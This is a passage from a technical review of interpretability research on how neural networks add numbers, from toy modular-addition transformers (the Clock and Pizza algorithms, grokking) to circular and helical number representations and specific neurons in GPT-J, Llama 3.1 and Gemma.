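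Nanda and colleagues then removed parts of the logits. Removing any one of the five key frequencies clearly raised the loss, which grows as the network gives less probability to the right answer. Removing any other frequency did no harm. Removing everything except the key frequencies lowered the loss by 70%, which suggests that the rest was noise left over from training.

They also replaced neurons with formulas. For 433 of the 512 neurons, an expression in sines and cosines of a single frequency explained more than 85% of the variance in the neuron's activation. Replacing all 433 with these expressions left the network's accuracy unchanged and raised its loss by only 3%. Nikankin and colleagues did not run this test on the heuristic neurons in Llama 3, so the evidence for the toy model is much stronger on this point.

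Four more networks with different random starting weights used the same algorithm, with three or four circles each, but the frequencies differed by chance.

Nanda and colleagues showed that the MLP's output contained the results of the multiplications the Clock algorithm needs, but not how the MLP's neurons produced them. The algorithm has to multiply cos(wa) by cos(wb), and a transformer has few places where it multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input. Attention is one, because a head multiplies the vector it copies by an attention weight. In the main network, two of the four heads form such products, each at one frequency, while the other two mostly make the number vectors larger. The MLP therefore seems to form the products for the other three frequencies.

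### What happens before the jump

Once they knew the key frequencies, Nanda and colleagues could follow the algorithm through training by measuring how well the network did with only these frequencies, and how well it did on the training prompts without them. For the first 1,400 epochs, the network memorised the training answers. From then until about epoch 9,400, it relied increasingly on the key frequencies, although its performance on unseen prompts barely changed. That performance jumped between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, as the memorised answers disappeared from the weights.

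The cause appears to be weight decay, a training rule that keeps shrinking all weights. The circles solve the task with smaller weights than a table of stored answers, so weight decay favours them once both are present. Without weight decay or other regularisation, the networks did not grok. With enough training prompts, performance on seen and unseen prompts improved together, with no delay.

For thousands of epochs, then, the network contained both a developing algorithm and a store of memorised sums, but its accuracy on unseen prompts showed little sign of the algorithm. A language model could contain a similar mixture if its training stopped before anything like this cleanup.

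### A second algorithm on the same circles

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that a small change to the network leads to a different algorithm. They trained one-layer transformers to add modulo 59, one version with normal attention and one with constant attention. Constant attention always passed the two number vectors to the equals sign in the same proportion, so it could not multiply anything. Both versions learned the task perfectly and placed the numbers on circles.

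The network with constant attention uses what Zhong and colleagues call the Pizza algorithm. It averages the two points, which gives a point inside the circle:

$$\frac{1}{2}(E_a + E_b) = \cos\!\left(\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\left[\cos\!\left(\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\right),\ \sin\!\left(\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\right)\right]$$

Here $E_a$ and $E_b$ are the points for a and b. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network only has to find which line the midpoint is on, much like finding which slice of a pizza a piece of topping is on.

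Modulo 7 with k = 1, the midpoint of 5 and 4 lies at 231.4°, as does the midpoint of 6 and 3, which also add up to 2. The midpoint of 1 and 1 lies on the opposite side of the centre, at 51.4°. Doubling any of these angles gives 102.9°, the position of 2. The network can approximate the doubling without multiplying its inputs, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t and a pair of simple neurons can compute an absolute value.

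The disadvantage is that the midpoint may lie close to the centre. For 5 and 4 it is 0.90 from the centre of a circle with radius 1, but for 6 and 3, which are almost opposite each other, it is only 0.22. The logits shrink in the same proportion:

$$\text{logit}(c) \propto \left|\cos\!\left(\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\right| \cos(w(a+b-c))$$

A second circle can make up for this. With k = 2, the midpoint of 6 and 3 is 0.90 from the centre.

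The extra factor let Zhong and colleagues identify a network's algorithm from its outputs. The logit of the right answer should depend on the difference between the two numbers in a Pizza network but not in a Clock network. They divided how much this logit varied among pairs with the same difference by how much it varied overall. The ratio was 0.17 in the network with constant attention and 0.85 in the other.

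The second test measured how the logits respond to small changes in each number's vector. Changing either vector has the same effect if the network uses only the average of the two vectors, but if it multiplies them, the effect of changing one depends on the other. The similarity between the two responses was 99% with constant attention and 33% with normal attention.

Zhong and colleagues also restricted each network to one circle at a time. The Pizza formula then explained about 99% of the variance in the logits of the constant-attention network, and the Clock formula about 75%. With one circle this network got only 32.8% of the sums right, and with three it got 91.4%. So each circle carries out the same procedure imperfectly and is less reliable on different pairs of numbers, and the network does well because it adds up their outputs.

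To see when each algorithm appears, Zhong and colleagues trained many networks with attention ranging from constant to normal. Networks with attention closer to normal mostly used the Clock, and those with attention closer to constant mostly used the Pizza, with a fairly sharp change between them. Wider networks switched to the Clock only when attention was closer to normal. Zhong and colleagues suggest that some networks near the boundary may combine the two, with some circles working as Clocks and others as Pizzas.

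Many of the networks that Zhong and colleagues trained fitted neither description. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that had learned the task had clearly circular embeddings, and the share fell to between 6% and 12% for transformers with two to four layers. The other networks' embeddings formed lines or more complicated curves, which the researchers did not analyse in detail.

### How the neurons double an angle

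Zhong and colleagues checked the doubling step by running the MLP on every input. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) explained how the MLP's neurons carry out this step in the same kind of network with constant attention.

Each neuron responds to one direction in the plane of a circle. It fires in proportion to how far the midpoint lies in that direction, and not at all if the midpoint lies on the other side. Its output raises the logits in a wave pattern, and the angle that fixes the position of this wave is almost exactly twice the angle of the neuron's input direction. The neurons' directions are spread fairly evenly around the circle. If there were infinitely many of them, the sum of their contributions would be an integral with an exact solution:

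$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \text{ReLU}\!\left[\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}+\phi\right)\right]\cos(wc+2\phi)\,d\phi = \tfrac{2}{3}\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

ReLU replaces negative values with zero, and φ is the neuron's angle. Each real neuron works like one rectangle in a numerical estimate of the area under a curve. In the network that Yip and colleagues studied most closely, the estimate was within 3% to 5% of the exact value at all four frequencies. No neuron doubles the angle by itself, and the general rule appears only in the sum of the neurons at a frequency.

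They repeated the analysis on 150 more networks. In 100 of the 151, every neuron had the same main frequency in its input and output, as the explanation requires. In another 27, fewer than ten neurons broke the pattern. In those 100 networks, the estimates were within 10% for 82% of the circles. The explanation therefore fits most of the networks but not all, although they differed only in their random starting weights and in the choice of training pairs.

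The results also complicated the distinction between the two algorithms. The Clock formula explained 98% of the variance in the complete network's logits, and the Pizza formula only 86%, even though attention in this network could not multiply. Yip and colleagues traced this to a weaker second wave in most neurons, at twice the neuron's main frequency. This second wave helps the right answer most when the two numbers are nearly opposite each other, where the Pizza algorithm is weakest. Zhong and colleagues had also noticed matching circles at doubled frequency, but thought they contributed little to the final predictions. They compared the formulas after isolating one circle, which would have removed the second wave and may explain why the Pizza formula fitted so much better in their test.

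A network can average its inputs, as in the Pizza algorithm, and still produce logits that look like those of the Clock algorithm. A good fit between a formula and a model's output is therefore weak evidence about how the model computed that output.

### Whether the variety is real

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that these are all versions of a single algorithm. They start from the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets one do a calculation modulo a large number by doing it modulo several smaller ones. To add modulo 91, for example, one can add modulo 7 and modulo 13 separately. If the sum leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, the answer modulo 91 must be 10, the only number below 91 that fits both.

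A neuron whose activation follows a wave can pick out numbers with a certain remainder. Modulo 66, a wave of frequency 11 repeats exactly every six numbers, so it depends only on the remainder after division by 6. The numbers that share such a remainder form a coset. Modulo 67, which is prime, a wave of the same frequency only approximately repeats every six numbers. If it equals 1 at 0, it equals 0.996 at 6, 0.98 at 12 and 0.96 at 18. The neuron then fires for a group of numbers that almost share a remainder, which McCracken and colleagues call an approximate coset.

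In McCracken and colleagues' account, the network uses a handful of frequencies. For each frequency, it has neurons that fire when the answer belongs to a certain approximate coset, and it adds their outputs. Only the right answer belongs to all of the cosets that receive strong support. The Clock and the Pizza are two ways of making such neurons. McCracken and colleagues compare this to breadth-first search, a standard method for exploring a set of linked points, which remains the same algorithm whichever data structure a programmer uses.

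The account also predicts that, if the frequencies are random, the number a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. For modulus 113, its formula shows that six random frequencies are enough to give a 90% probability that the correct answer's logit exceeds every other by at least a tenth of the maximum logit. Six is close to the five frequencies that Nanda and colleagues found. Across networks trained with many different moduli, the number of frequencies closely followed a logarithmic curve.

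The description was tested on MLPs and transformers with one to four layers. In the MLPs, replacing every neuron with a sum of simple waves kept accuracy at 100%. In the transformers, this worked for the first layer, but later layers also contained waves that depended directly on a + b. Networks trained modulo 66 tended to learn frequencies that give exact cosets, which is some evidence that exact remainders are useful to the networks when they exist.

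Whether these networks all work the same way depends on how much detail the description leaves out. Any neuron that follows a single wave and fires only when the wave is positive will fire on an approximate coset, so the cosets follow from the waves. The coset description doesn't settle whether a network multiplies or averages its inputs, which the tests by Zhong and colleagues can still distinguish, but it does show that the two algorithms lead to similar neurons. The networks without circular embeddings may be less of an exception than they seem. Zhong and colleagues looked for circles in the main directions of the embeddings, while McCracken and colleagues fitted waves to the neurons, and a network could fail the first test and pass the second.

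*On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) proposes a similar unification. If each input number is represented as a point on a circle, a pair of inputs corresponds to a point on a torus (the surface of a doughnut), and the answer corresponds to a point on a circle. Under this hypothesis, all the architectures approximate the same map from the torus to the circle and differ only in the intermediate steps.

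### When the numbers arrive as variables

In all of these experiments, the network received the two numbers directly. In *Assign and Add*, Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026) made the task a little more like ordinary text. Their prompts give values to some letters, such as c = 1, b = 17 and a = 42, and then ask for a sum modulo 59, such as b + 19. A two-layer transformer with one attention head per layer has to find the value of b before it can answer 36.

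The training data excluded about 30% of the number pairs in every form, so if the network never saw 1 + 3, it also never saw c + 3 with c equal to 1. It still answered 99.4% of the sums with these pairs correctly. It also got 99.6% right when a letter appeared in a position it had never occupied in training.

The network does this by using the same MLP for both kinds of sum. Attention finds the letters' values and moves them to the equals sign, and the MLP receives almost the same vector for "b + 19" as for "17 + 19". When Exoo and colleagues ran only the last part of the network, feeding the MLP the sum of the two number vectors, it gave the right answer for 99.94% of all pairs. The one MLP neuron they plot closely matches the expected pattern of waves.

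The network learned to add plain numbers in the first 5,000 training steps, then learned to look up letters within about a hundred steps, and corrected its routing of one letter only after step 14,500. A second run had similar jumps at other times.

This shows that a circular addition mechanism can be part of a larger task, as it would have to be in a language model. But the extra task is a simple look-up, and the addition is still modular. Exoo and colleagues analysed the internal mechanism of only one trained network. They found that networks had to be trained on at least a quarter of all number pairs before they could add the rest.

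### From toy models to ordinary sums

Circles also appear outside transformers that add two numbers. In *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026), an image-generating network learned modular addition from pictures and also combined periodic features through trigonometric identities. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) extends the account to multiplication modulo a prime. Modulo 7, every number except 0 is a power of 3, so a network can multiply 2 (3²) by 6 (3³) by adding the exponents, which gives 3⁵, or 5. Researchers had missed the waves in such networks because they looked for them over the numbers in their usual order rather than over the exponents.

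All of these tasks are still modular. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which studied related tasks from group theory, calls the Fourier method specific to modular addition. The behaviour also seems to change as the task grows. In *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024), grokking weakened as the number of terms in the sum rose from two to five.

The toy models show that ordinary training can produce an exact algorithm from embeddings, attention and an MLP, the same kinds of parts that Llama 3 has. This makes it reasonable to look for the Clock in pretrained language models, as researchers have since done. It is less clear whether one should expect to find it there, because the toy task differs from a language model's situation in several ways that favour a clean solution.

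The most important difference is the wrap-around. Modulo 113, the numbers 112 and 0 are neighbours, and the network never has to represent how large a number is. In ordinary addition, 226 + 68 must give 294, not 284 or 194. A circle that repeats every 10 numbers gives 294 and 284 the same angle. A circle that repeats every 1,000 numbers separates them, but its scores for 294 and 295 differ by only about 0.00002. A model could combine circles with periods of 10, 100 and 1,000, or add some other code for size. The modular experiments can't show which of these to expect, because every wave in them completes a whole number of cycles over the modulus and size doesn't matter.

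Training also differs. Nanda's network was trained on the same 3,800 sums 40,000 times, while weight decay steadily removed unnecessary components, until its loss was almost zero. In a language model's training data, sums are scattered through text on other subjects, and most appear rarely or never. Arithmetic is a small part of what the model has to predict, and a set of rules that is right most of the time may already provide most of the possible reduction in loss. Llama 3 8B still gets about 3% of short additions wrong, so if it has an exact algorithm, something else interferes with it.

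Nanda and colleagues point out that larger models solve harder tasks with more and larger circuits, and that their analysis took a great deal of manual work on one small network. Even among toy models, whether a network learned Clock or Pizza depended on its width and the strength of its attention, and clear circles in the embeddings became rarer with more layers. Extending either trend from four layers to the 32 of Llama 3 8B would be risky, but neither gives a reason to expect the textbook Clock there.

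Researchers could test the small model on every possible input, and its circles accounted for nearly all of its performance. Finding circles in a language model would be only a first step towards showing that they account for a similar share of its performance on arithmetic.

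## The case that large models add by rotating numbers on circles

Pretrained language models also represent numbers on circles, even though ordinary sums do not wrap around. The main circles repeat every 2, 5, 10 or 100 numbers, which suits decimal notation. Several researchers conclude that these models add much as the toy networks do, by combining the angles of the two numbers. If so, a large model adds with one structured procedure, repeated on a few circles, rather than a loose collection of rules.

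### Waves in a fine-tuned GPT-2

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, a 48-layer model, on questions such as "Put together 15 and 93", with numbers up to 260. The model then answered 99.74% of unseen questions correctly. Its predictions between layers 20 and 30, read with the logit lens, were usually wrong but often within 10 of the right answer, so the model seems to approximate first and refine later.

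They then examined what each layer adds to the logits of the number tokens. For 15 + 93, most MLP layers favour numbers close to 108, and some layers also favour numbers at regular intervals. The MLP in layer 33 raises the logits of even numbers, and the attention output of layer 40 mostly consists of waves that repeat every 5 and every 10 numbers. Across all test questions, the most prominent waves had periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10.

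The waves complement each other, as the circles do in the toy networks. A wave with a period of 520 favours numbers around 108 but barely separates neighbours, while a wave with a period of 2 separates neighbours but does not distinguish large numbers from small ones. In this example, the sum of the five strongest waves in the final logits peaks at 108.

Zhou and colleagues tested whether the model's accuracy depends on the waves by filtering them out of the layers' outputs. They counted a wave as short if it repeats at least once every 10 numbers or so. The table shows the model's accuracy after filtering.

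| Filtered layers | Long waves removed | Short waves removed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| Attention only | 99.1% | 78.4% |
| MLPs only | 35.9% | 98.1% |
| Both | 5.9% | 27.1% |

Without the MLPs' long waves, the model still got the last digit right but was often off by 10, 50 or 100. Without the attention layers' short waves, it was off by less than 6. Zhou and colleagues conclude that MLPs mainly supply the size of the answer and attention layers mainly supply its remainders. But the MLPs must also supply some information about remainders, because removing their short waves does little harm by itself but a great deal when the attention layers' short waves are also missing.

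The waves come from pretraining. A copy of GPT-2-XL that learned the task from random starting weights had no waves, reached only 94.4% accuracy, and was often off by one. The much smaller GPT-2-small reached 54% from random weights, but 100% in all five runs with fixed pretrained embeddings. This shows that the pretrained model had already learned something very useful for addition from ordinary text. It doesn't prove that the waves made the difference, because the embeddings contain more than waves.

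Training a model on thousands of sums might give it a method it would not otherwise have, so Zhou and colleagues also tested GPT-J and Phi-2 (2.7 billion parameters) with four solved examples in the prompt and no extra training. Both had waves with similar periods, and most of their wrong answers were off by a multiple of 10 (93% for GPT-J and 73% for Phi-2), as one would expect if the short waves were more reliable than the long ones.

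### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, considered the results from models without extra training preliminary and set out to find the whole procedure such models use. They tested GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B (a later version of Llama 3 8B) on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. With a short instruction in the prompt, the models got 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% right, respectively. GPT-J and Pythia do far worse on the range up to 300 that Nikankin and colleagues used, so the smaller range is better for studying how they add successfully.

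Most of the analysis concerns GPT-J, whose MLPs have no gates and are easier to interpret. After its first layer, the vectors for the number tokens contain waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10. They also have a direction along which the numbers from 0 to 99 lie in order, almost evenly spaced. A point that goes round a circle while also moving steadily along a line traces a helix, like the handrail of a spiral staircase. Kantamneni and Tegmark use the word for a combination of one line and several circles:

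$$h_a = C\,B(a)^T$$

$$B(a) = \left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{2},\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{5},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{5},\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{10},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{10},\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{100},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{100}\right]$$

Here $h_a$ is the residual stream at the token for a. The matrix C assigns a direction in the residual stream to each of the nine functions in B(a), and linear regression finds the values of C that fit best. The sine with period 2 is zero for every whole number, so it adds nothing. On the circle with period 10, the number 68, for example, lies at 288°, at the same point as 8, 18 and 28. On the circle with period 100, it lies at 244.8°, between 67 and 69.

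The researchers chose the periods partly by judgement. They included 100 because its wave was strong and people write numbers in base 10. The wave with period 2 stood out when they analysed 360 numbers but not 361, and they kept it because it helped in the causal tests.

Those tests used activation patching, but with the fitted helix in place of a stored activation. In a sum such as 41 + 68, for example, the researchers replaced the vector at 41 with the helix for 26. If the helix preserves what the model uses, the logit of 94 should rise about as much as it does with the real vector. They compared the helix with three other simplified versions:

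- **Circles:** the same formula without the line.
- **PCA:** the real vector reduced to the nine directions along which the number vectors vary most, which principal component analysis (PCA) finds.
- **Polynomial:** a smooth curve made from the first nine powers of a.

The table gives the average rise in the right answer's logit at the layer where each version worked best.

| Task | Real vector | Helix | Circles | PCA | Polynomial |
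|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.83 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.52 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 4.85 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| a ÷ 5, whole part | 5.48 | 4.55 | 4.25 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| x − a = 0, find x | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.34 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

For addition, the helix achieves 86% of the effect of the real vector, compared with 73% for PCA and 37% for the polynomial. The polynomial has as many terms as the helix, so the helix does better because its terms are periodic. The helix's linear part adds little to its circles. PCA is a demanding comparison because it starts from the real vectors, but it keeps the directions with the most variation, which may not be the ones that matter for addition.

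Further checks make it unlikely that the formula is flexible enough to fit anything. A helix fitted to 80% of the numbers did better than PCA on the other 20%. When the researchers shuffled the numbers before fitting, the helix had no effect on the answer. Removing the helix directions from the residual stream harmed addition about as much as removing the entire vector.

The helix fits other operations less well. PCA does better than the helix in multiplication, integer division and the small equation, so the model must use information about numbers that the helix leaves out. In division by 5, the circles give no advantage even over a smooth curve. The helix therefore describes how GPT-J represents numbers for addition and subtraction, but only part of how it represents them in general.

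A model could add two numbers by adding their positions on a line, but a circle tolerates noise better. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that a straight line fitted GPT-J's number vectors almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.997. But when they added two positions on this line and picked the nearest number, they got fewer than 20% of sums with answers up to 100 right, while GPT-J got more than 80% right. Even small irregularities on the line are larger than the gap between neighbouring numbers. On a circle with period 10, that gap is 36°, so the same amount of noise causes fewer errors.

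### Four stages in GPT-J

The helix shows how GPT-J represents the two numbers it receives. To explain how it adds them, Kantamneni and Tegmark propose a version of the Clock algorithm with four stages:

1. The model represents a and b as helices at their own tokens.
2. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the last position.
3. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 turn them into a helix for a + b, with some help from attention.
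4. The MLPs in layers 19 to 27, along with a few heads, turn the helix for a + b into logits.

The second stage has good support. Patching 20 of GPT-J's 448 attention heads had 84% of the effect of patching them all. The researchers then limited 11 of these heads to outputting only the helices for a and b, five to only the helix for a + b, and four to all three. The 20 heads still kept almost 80% of their effect. Most of them therefore move numbers or help to write the answer, and only the four mixed heads might take part in the addition itself. This agrees with Stolfo and colleagues' finding that attention in GPT-J carried the operands and later MLPs carried the result.

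For the last two stages, they compared each MLP's direct effect on the logits with its effect through later layers. Most of the effect of MLPs 14 to 18 passes through later layers, and a helix for a + b fits their outputs better with each layer. From layer 19 on, the fit gets worse and more of the effect is direct. One would expect this pattern if the earlier MLPs prepared the answer and the later ones converted it into a token. At some layers, the nine functions of the a + b helix reproduced the last position's state better than a PCA with 27 directions.

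Kantamneni and Tegmark also tested individual neurons. They estimated the importance of every neuron at the last position, kept the top 1% (4,587 neurons), and set all others to their average activation. GPT-J still completed 80% of the prompts. The inputs to these neurons rise and fall in waves as a, b and a + b change, and the commonest periods are again 2, 5, 10 and 100. A neuron's preactivation, the value it receives before it applies its nonlinear function, can be approximated as

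$$N(a,b) = \sum_{t \in \{a,\,b,\,a+b\}} \left[ c_t\, t + \sum_{T \in \{2,5,10,100\}} c_{Tt} \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi}{T}(t - d_{Tt})\right) \right]$$

The constants c set the strength of each term, and the constants d set where each wave peaks. Each neuron's formula has 27 adjustable values, compared with 10,000 possible addition problems. When the researchers replaced the real preactivations of the top neurons with these formulas, the model performed about 75% as well as with the real ones.

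Nanda and colleagues ran this kind of replacement test on their toy model, where it left accuracy unchanged. In GPT-J, the replacement loses a quarter of the performance, which suggests that the formula captures most but not all of what these neurons respond to. The formula also includes a + b as an input, so it can describe a neuron that responds to a finished answer without explaining how the model computed that answer. The terms for a and b matter more in the neurons of layers 14 to 18, while the terms for a + b matter more in later neurons.

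The evidence is weakest for the third stage, the addition itself. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the MLPs use the identity for the cosine of a sum, as in the Clock algorithm, but say they could not isolate this calculation. The a + b helix is therefore only indirect evidence for the Clock, since a model that computed the sum another way could still represent it in the same form as every other number. The Pizza algorithm, for example, also adds on circles, but does not multiply the two inputs as the Clock does.

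The evidence is also weaker in Llama 3.1 8B, the most accurate of the three models. The helix for a describes Llama's number tokens well, but the helix for a + b has less effect at the last position than in GPT-J and Pythia. Kantamneni and Tegmark point out that Llama's MLPs have gates and that the neurons Nikankin and colleagues described in Llama look different from GPT-J's. They think Llama probably uses a modified algorithm. Extending their results to larger numbers would also take further work, because GPT-J's number line has a sharp break at 100 and three-digit numbers seem to have a separate representation.

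### Twenty-eight neurons in Llama

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found neurons that carry out much of the missing step in Llama 3.1 8B. They began with questions such as "What month is six months after August?". The model represents the months on a circle, much as a toy model trained modulo 12 might represent its numbers. At the last position, where the model computes the answer, they could not reliably find this circle until layers 22 to 25, well after the answer had begun to appear. This suggests that the model does not compute the answer by moving six places round the circle of months.

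The researchers located the calculation with distributed alignment search, which keeps the model fixed and searches for a small set of directions that carry one variable, such as the starting month. If they copy only those directions from "six months after October" into "two months after April", the model should answer December, two months after October. Just before the MLP in layer 18, swapping the starting point or the interval worked in 93% to 99% of cases in questions about months, weekdays and hours. Just after that MLP, swapping the answer worked in 85% to 98% of cases, including in plain addition. The MLP in layer 18 therefore does a large part of the calculation. This layer is close to where the probes of Nikankin and Naganna first found the answer in Llama 3 8B.

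The model appears to answer all four kinds of question by ordinary addition. August is the eighth month, so six months after August is 6 + 8 = 14, which the later layers convert to February. When Feucht and colleagues copied the answer directions from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. Copying from a question about months into a plain sum produced 14 or 114 in more than 60% of cases, and never a month name.

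To find the neurons responsible, they looked for those in layer 18 whose output vectors lie largely within the answer directions. They set the threshold by eye, and 28 neurons passed it, about 0.2% of the layer. For questions about months, weekdays and hours, the model uses subsets of the same 28, plus one extra neuron for hours. The table gives the model's accuracy with these neurons switched off, and with all the others in layer 18 switched off instead. In the three calendar and clock tasks, the interval is at most one full cycle.

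| Task | Unchanged model | Without the 28 neurons | With only the 28 in layer 18 | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 95% | 24% | 86% | 0.5% |
| Months | 81% | 37% | 78% | 8% |
| Weekdays | 92% | 41% | 90% | 14% |
| Hours | 93% | 51% | 81% | 4% |

The 28 neurons also matter when the question is reworded, for instance to be about a deadline or a flight. Reversing the sign of their activations does even more harm than switching them off, and leaves only 3% of answers correct. A reversed vector points to the opposite side of the circle, so the neurons then support wrong answers. These tests leave the attention heads and all the other MLP layers intact, so the 86% means that the 28 neurons do most of what layer 18 contributes to addition, not that they could add by themselves.

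Each neuron's activation, averaged over all prompts with the same sum, repeats as the sum increases. The neurons fall into six groups, with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Feucht and colleagues trained linear probes on plain addition to find the circle for each period in the residual stream. The output vectors of each group line up with the circle of the same period, so a neuron that responds every 5 numbers contributes to the circle with period 5. Vectors from different groups are at right angles to one another, so the circles do not interfere.

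### How the neurons add 18 and 4

The gates that seemed to complicate the 2025 account may make the addition easier. Each neuron in Llama multiplies two matches with the residual stream h, one for a gate vector g and one for an "up" vector u, to set how much of its output vector d it adds:

$$\text{output} = \text{SiLU}(g \cdot h)\,(u \cdot h)\,d$$

The SiLU function leaves large positive values almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero. If the gate responds to one number and the up vector to the other, the neuron multiplies a function of the first number by a function of the second, which is the kind of product the Clock algorithm requires.

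For the question "what time is it four hours after 18:00?", 18 lies at 216° and 4 at 288° on the circle with period 5. The Clock subtracts the product of the sines, 0.56, from the product of the cosines, −0.25, to get −0.81. This is the cosine of 144°, the position of 2, 7, 12, 17 and 22. The table gives the corresponding angles on all six circles.

| Period | Angle of 18 | Angle of 4 | Angle of the sum | Numbers at that angle |
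|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 0° | 0° | All even numbers |
| 5 | 216° | 288° | 144° | 2, 7, 12, 17, 22, 27, … |
| 10 | 288° | 144° | 72° | 2, 12, 22, 32, … |
| 20 | 324° | 72° | 36° | 2, 22, 42, 62, … |
| 50 | 129.6° | 28.8° | 158.4° | 22, 72, 122, … |
| 100 | 64.8° | 14.4° | 79.2° | 22, 122, … |

The real neurons are less neat than the identity, and their responses are not smooth cosines. For example, the gate of one neuron with period 5 responds when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, such as 15:00, and its up vector responds when the interval leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 5, such as six or eleven hours. Each neuron can only push in one fixed direction on the circle, with varying strength. Feucht and colleagues plotted these pushes for "four hours after 18:00" on the circles with periods 2, 5, 10 and 20. For each period, the pushes add up to a vector that points to the angle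 for 22. The neurons produce this angle only as a group, as in the toy network that Yip and colleagues analysed.

The group with period 2 is the simplest. One of its two neurons fires when one number is even and the other odd, the second fires when both are even, and they push the output in opposite directions. Switching off only these two neurons moves probability from the right answer to neighbouring numbers with the wrong parity. The short periods therefore help the model distinguish the right answer from nearby numbers, as they do in GPT-2-XL.

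Since all six periods divide 100, the numbers 22 and 122 have the same angle on every circle, so the model must distinguish them in some other way. A months question never requires a sum above 100, so the directions copied from its result into a plain sum may contain nothing about the hundreds. This would explain why the copying sometimes produced 114 instead of 14. The line in the helix could supply the missing information. Kantamneni and Tegmark also found that many neurons in GPT-J add waves with a period of 200 to the logits, possibly to separate answers below 100 from those above.

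Feucht and colleagues partly fill the gap left in 2025 by identifying neurons that take in information about both numbers and write the angle of the sum, in the model for which the earlier evidence was weakest. But the clearest examples of multiplication come from questions about clock times, where the gate and the up vector respond mainly to different inputs in about 17 of the 28 neurons. In plain addition, both parts of every neuron respond to both numbers. Swapping a single number just before layer 18 also worked in only 62% to 64% of plain sums, so the model seems to have partly combined the numbers by then. It is less clear how these mixed neurons arrive at the right angle. Gated multiplication also can't explain GPT-J, whose MLPs have no gates.

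Feucht and colleagues got mixed results when they changed the angles directly. For "four months after March", they set every circle to the angle for 6 instead of 7, which should make the model answer June. This worked on average over many prompts, but only when they made the new signal ten times as strong as the original. It also failed on some questions, such as "three months after January". They take this as a sign that the circles at layer 18 do not fully control what later layers do.

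The set of 28 neurons is probably incomplete as well. When only these neurons remained active in layer 18, most of the new mistakes occurred in sums of two large numbers, which suggests that some neurons with long periods fell below the threshold. Feucht and colleagues also do not explain how later layers turn 14 into February. All these results come from one model, and the researchers caution against assuming that others contain the same mechanism.

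### A number code shared by addition and subtraction

If a model has a general code for numbers, it should use that code for the results of both addition and subtraction. Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond the Readout* using Gemma 4 12B, which accepts text and images. The same answer, 52, could come from 17 + 35 or from 91 − 39, either typed or shown in a picture. For each of the four combinations of operation and format, they used distributed alignment search to find 22 directions in layer 43 of 48 that control the answer.

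The researchers could change the results of subtractions using the directions found for addition, and the reverse. This had 77% of the effect of using the directions found for the task itself, on a scale where random directions score zero. The two operations therefore largely, but not entirely, share a code. Between typed and pictured versions of the same operation, the figure was only 53%, but it rose to 91% when the researchers rotated and rescaled one code to match the other. They left multiplication out of the comparison because its representation was more spread out and changed from layer to layer.

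Since both operations produce the same digits, the overlap might only reflect the token the model is about to write. Gemma writes numbers one digit at a time, which allowed Juan and colleagues to separate nine directions that affect the next digit from 13 that have no direct effect on it. The 13 still contained information about the whole answer. When the researchers changed only these 13 from encoding 52 to encoding 57, the model usually still wrote 5 first. In 78% of the cases where it did, its most likely second digit became 7. The model thus works out both digits before it writes the first. The researchers found the same arrangement in a second model, Ministral 3 14B.

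These experiments concern a layer close to the output, so they show how Gemma stores a result rather than how it adds. They also weaken the claim that circles explain addition in large models generally. Gemma's number vectors form a visible circle with period 10, but when Juan and colleagues kept only the 11 directions closest to the circles, they recovered 23% of the full effect on the answer, compared with 84% in Llama 3.1 8B. The other 11 recovered 7% alone, and the full effect appeared only when the researchers changed both sets together. Setting the angles directly gave the intended answer in 52% of cases in Llama but in about 5% in Gemma, close to chance.

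Juan and colleagues attribute the difference to a more distributed representation in Gemma. Tokenisation may also contribute, since Llama has a single token for 52, while Gemma has to combine two digits to represent the number and separate them again to write it. Kantamneni and Tegmark had already expected a model with one token per digit to need additional steps, and circles that represent whole numbers may be less useful to such a model.

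## The case for separate routes to the last digit and the rough size

A model might also split the work of addition, with some components finding the last digit of the answer and others estimating its size. On this view, as in the bag of heuristics, the answer comes from several partial sources, but each source has a definite job and works through a few steps of its own. The main evidence comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), in which researchers at the AI company Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in October 2024, completes "calc: 36+59=" with 95.

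### A replacement model with readable parts

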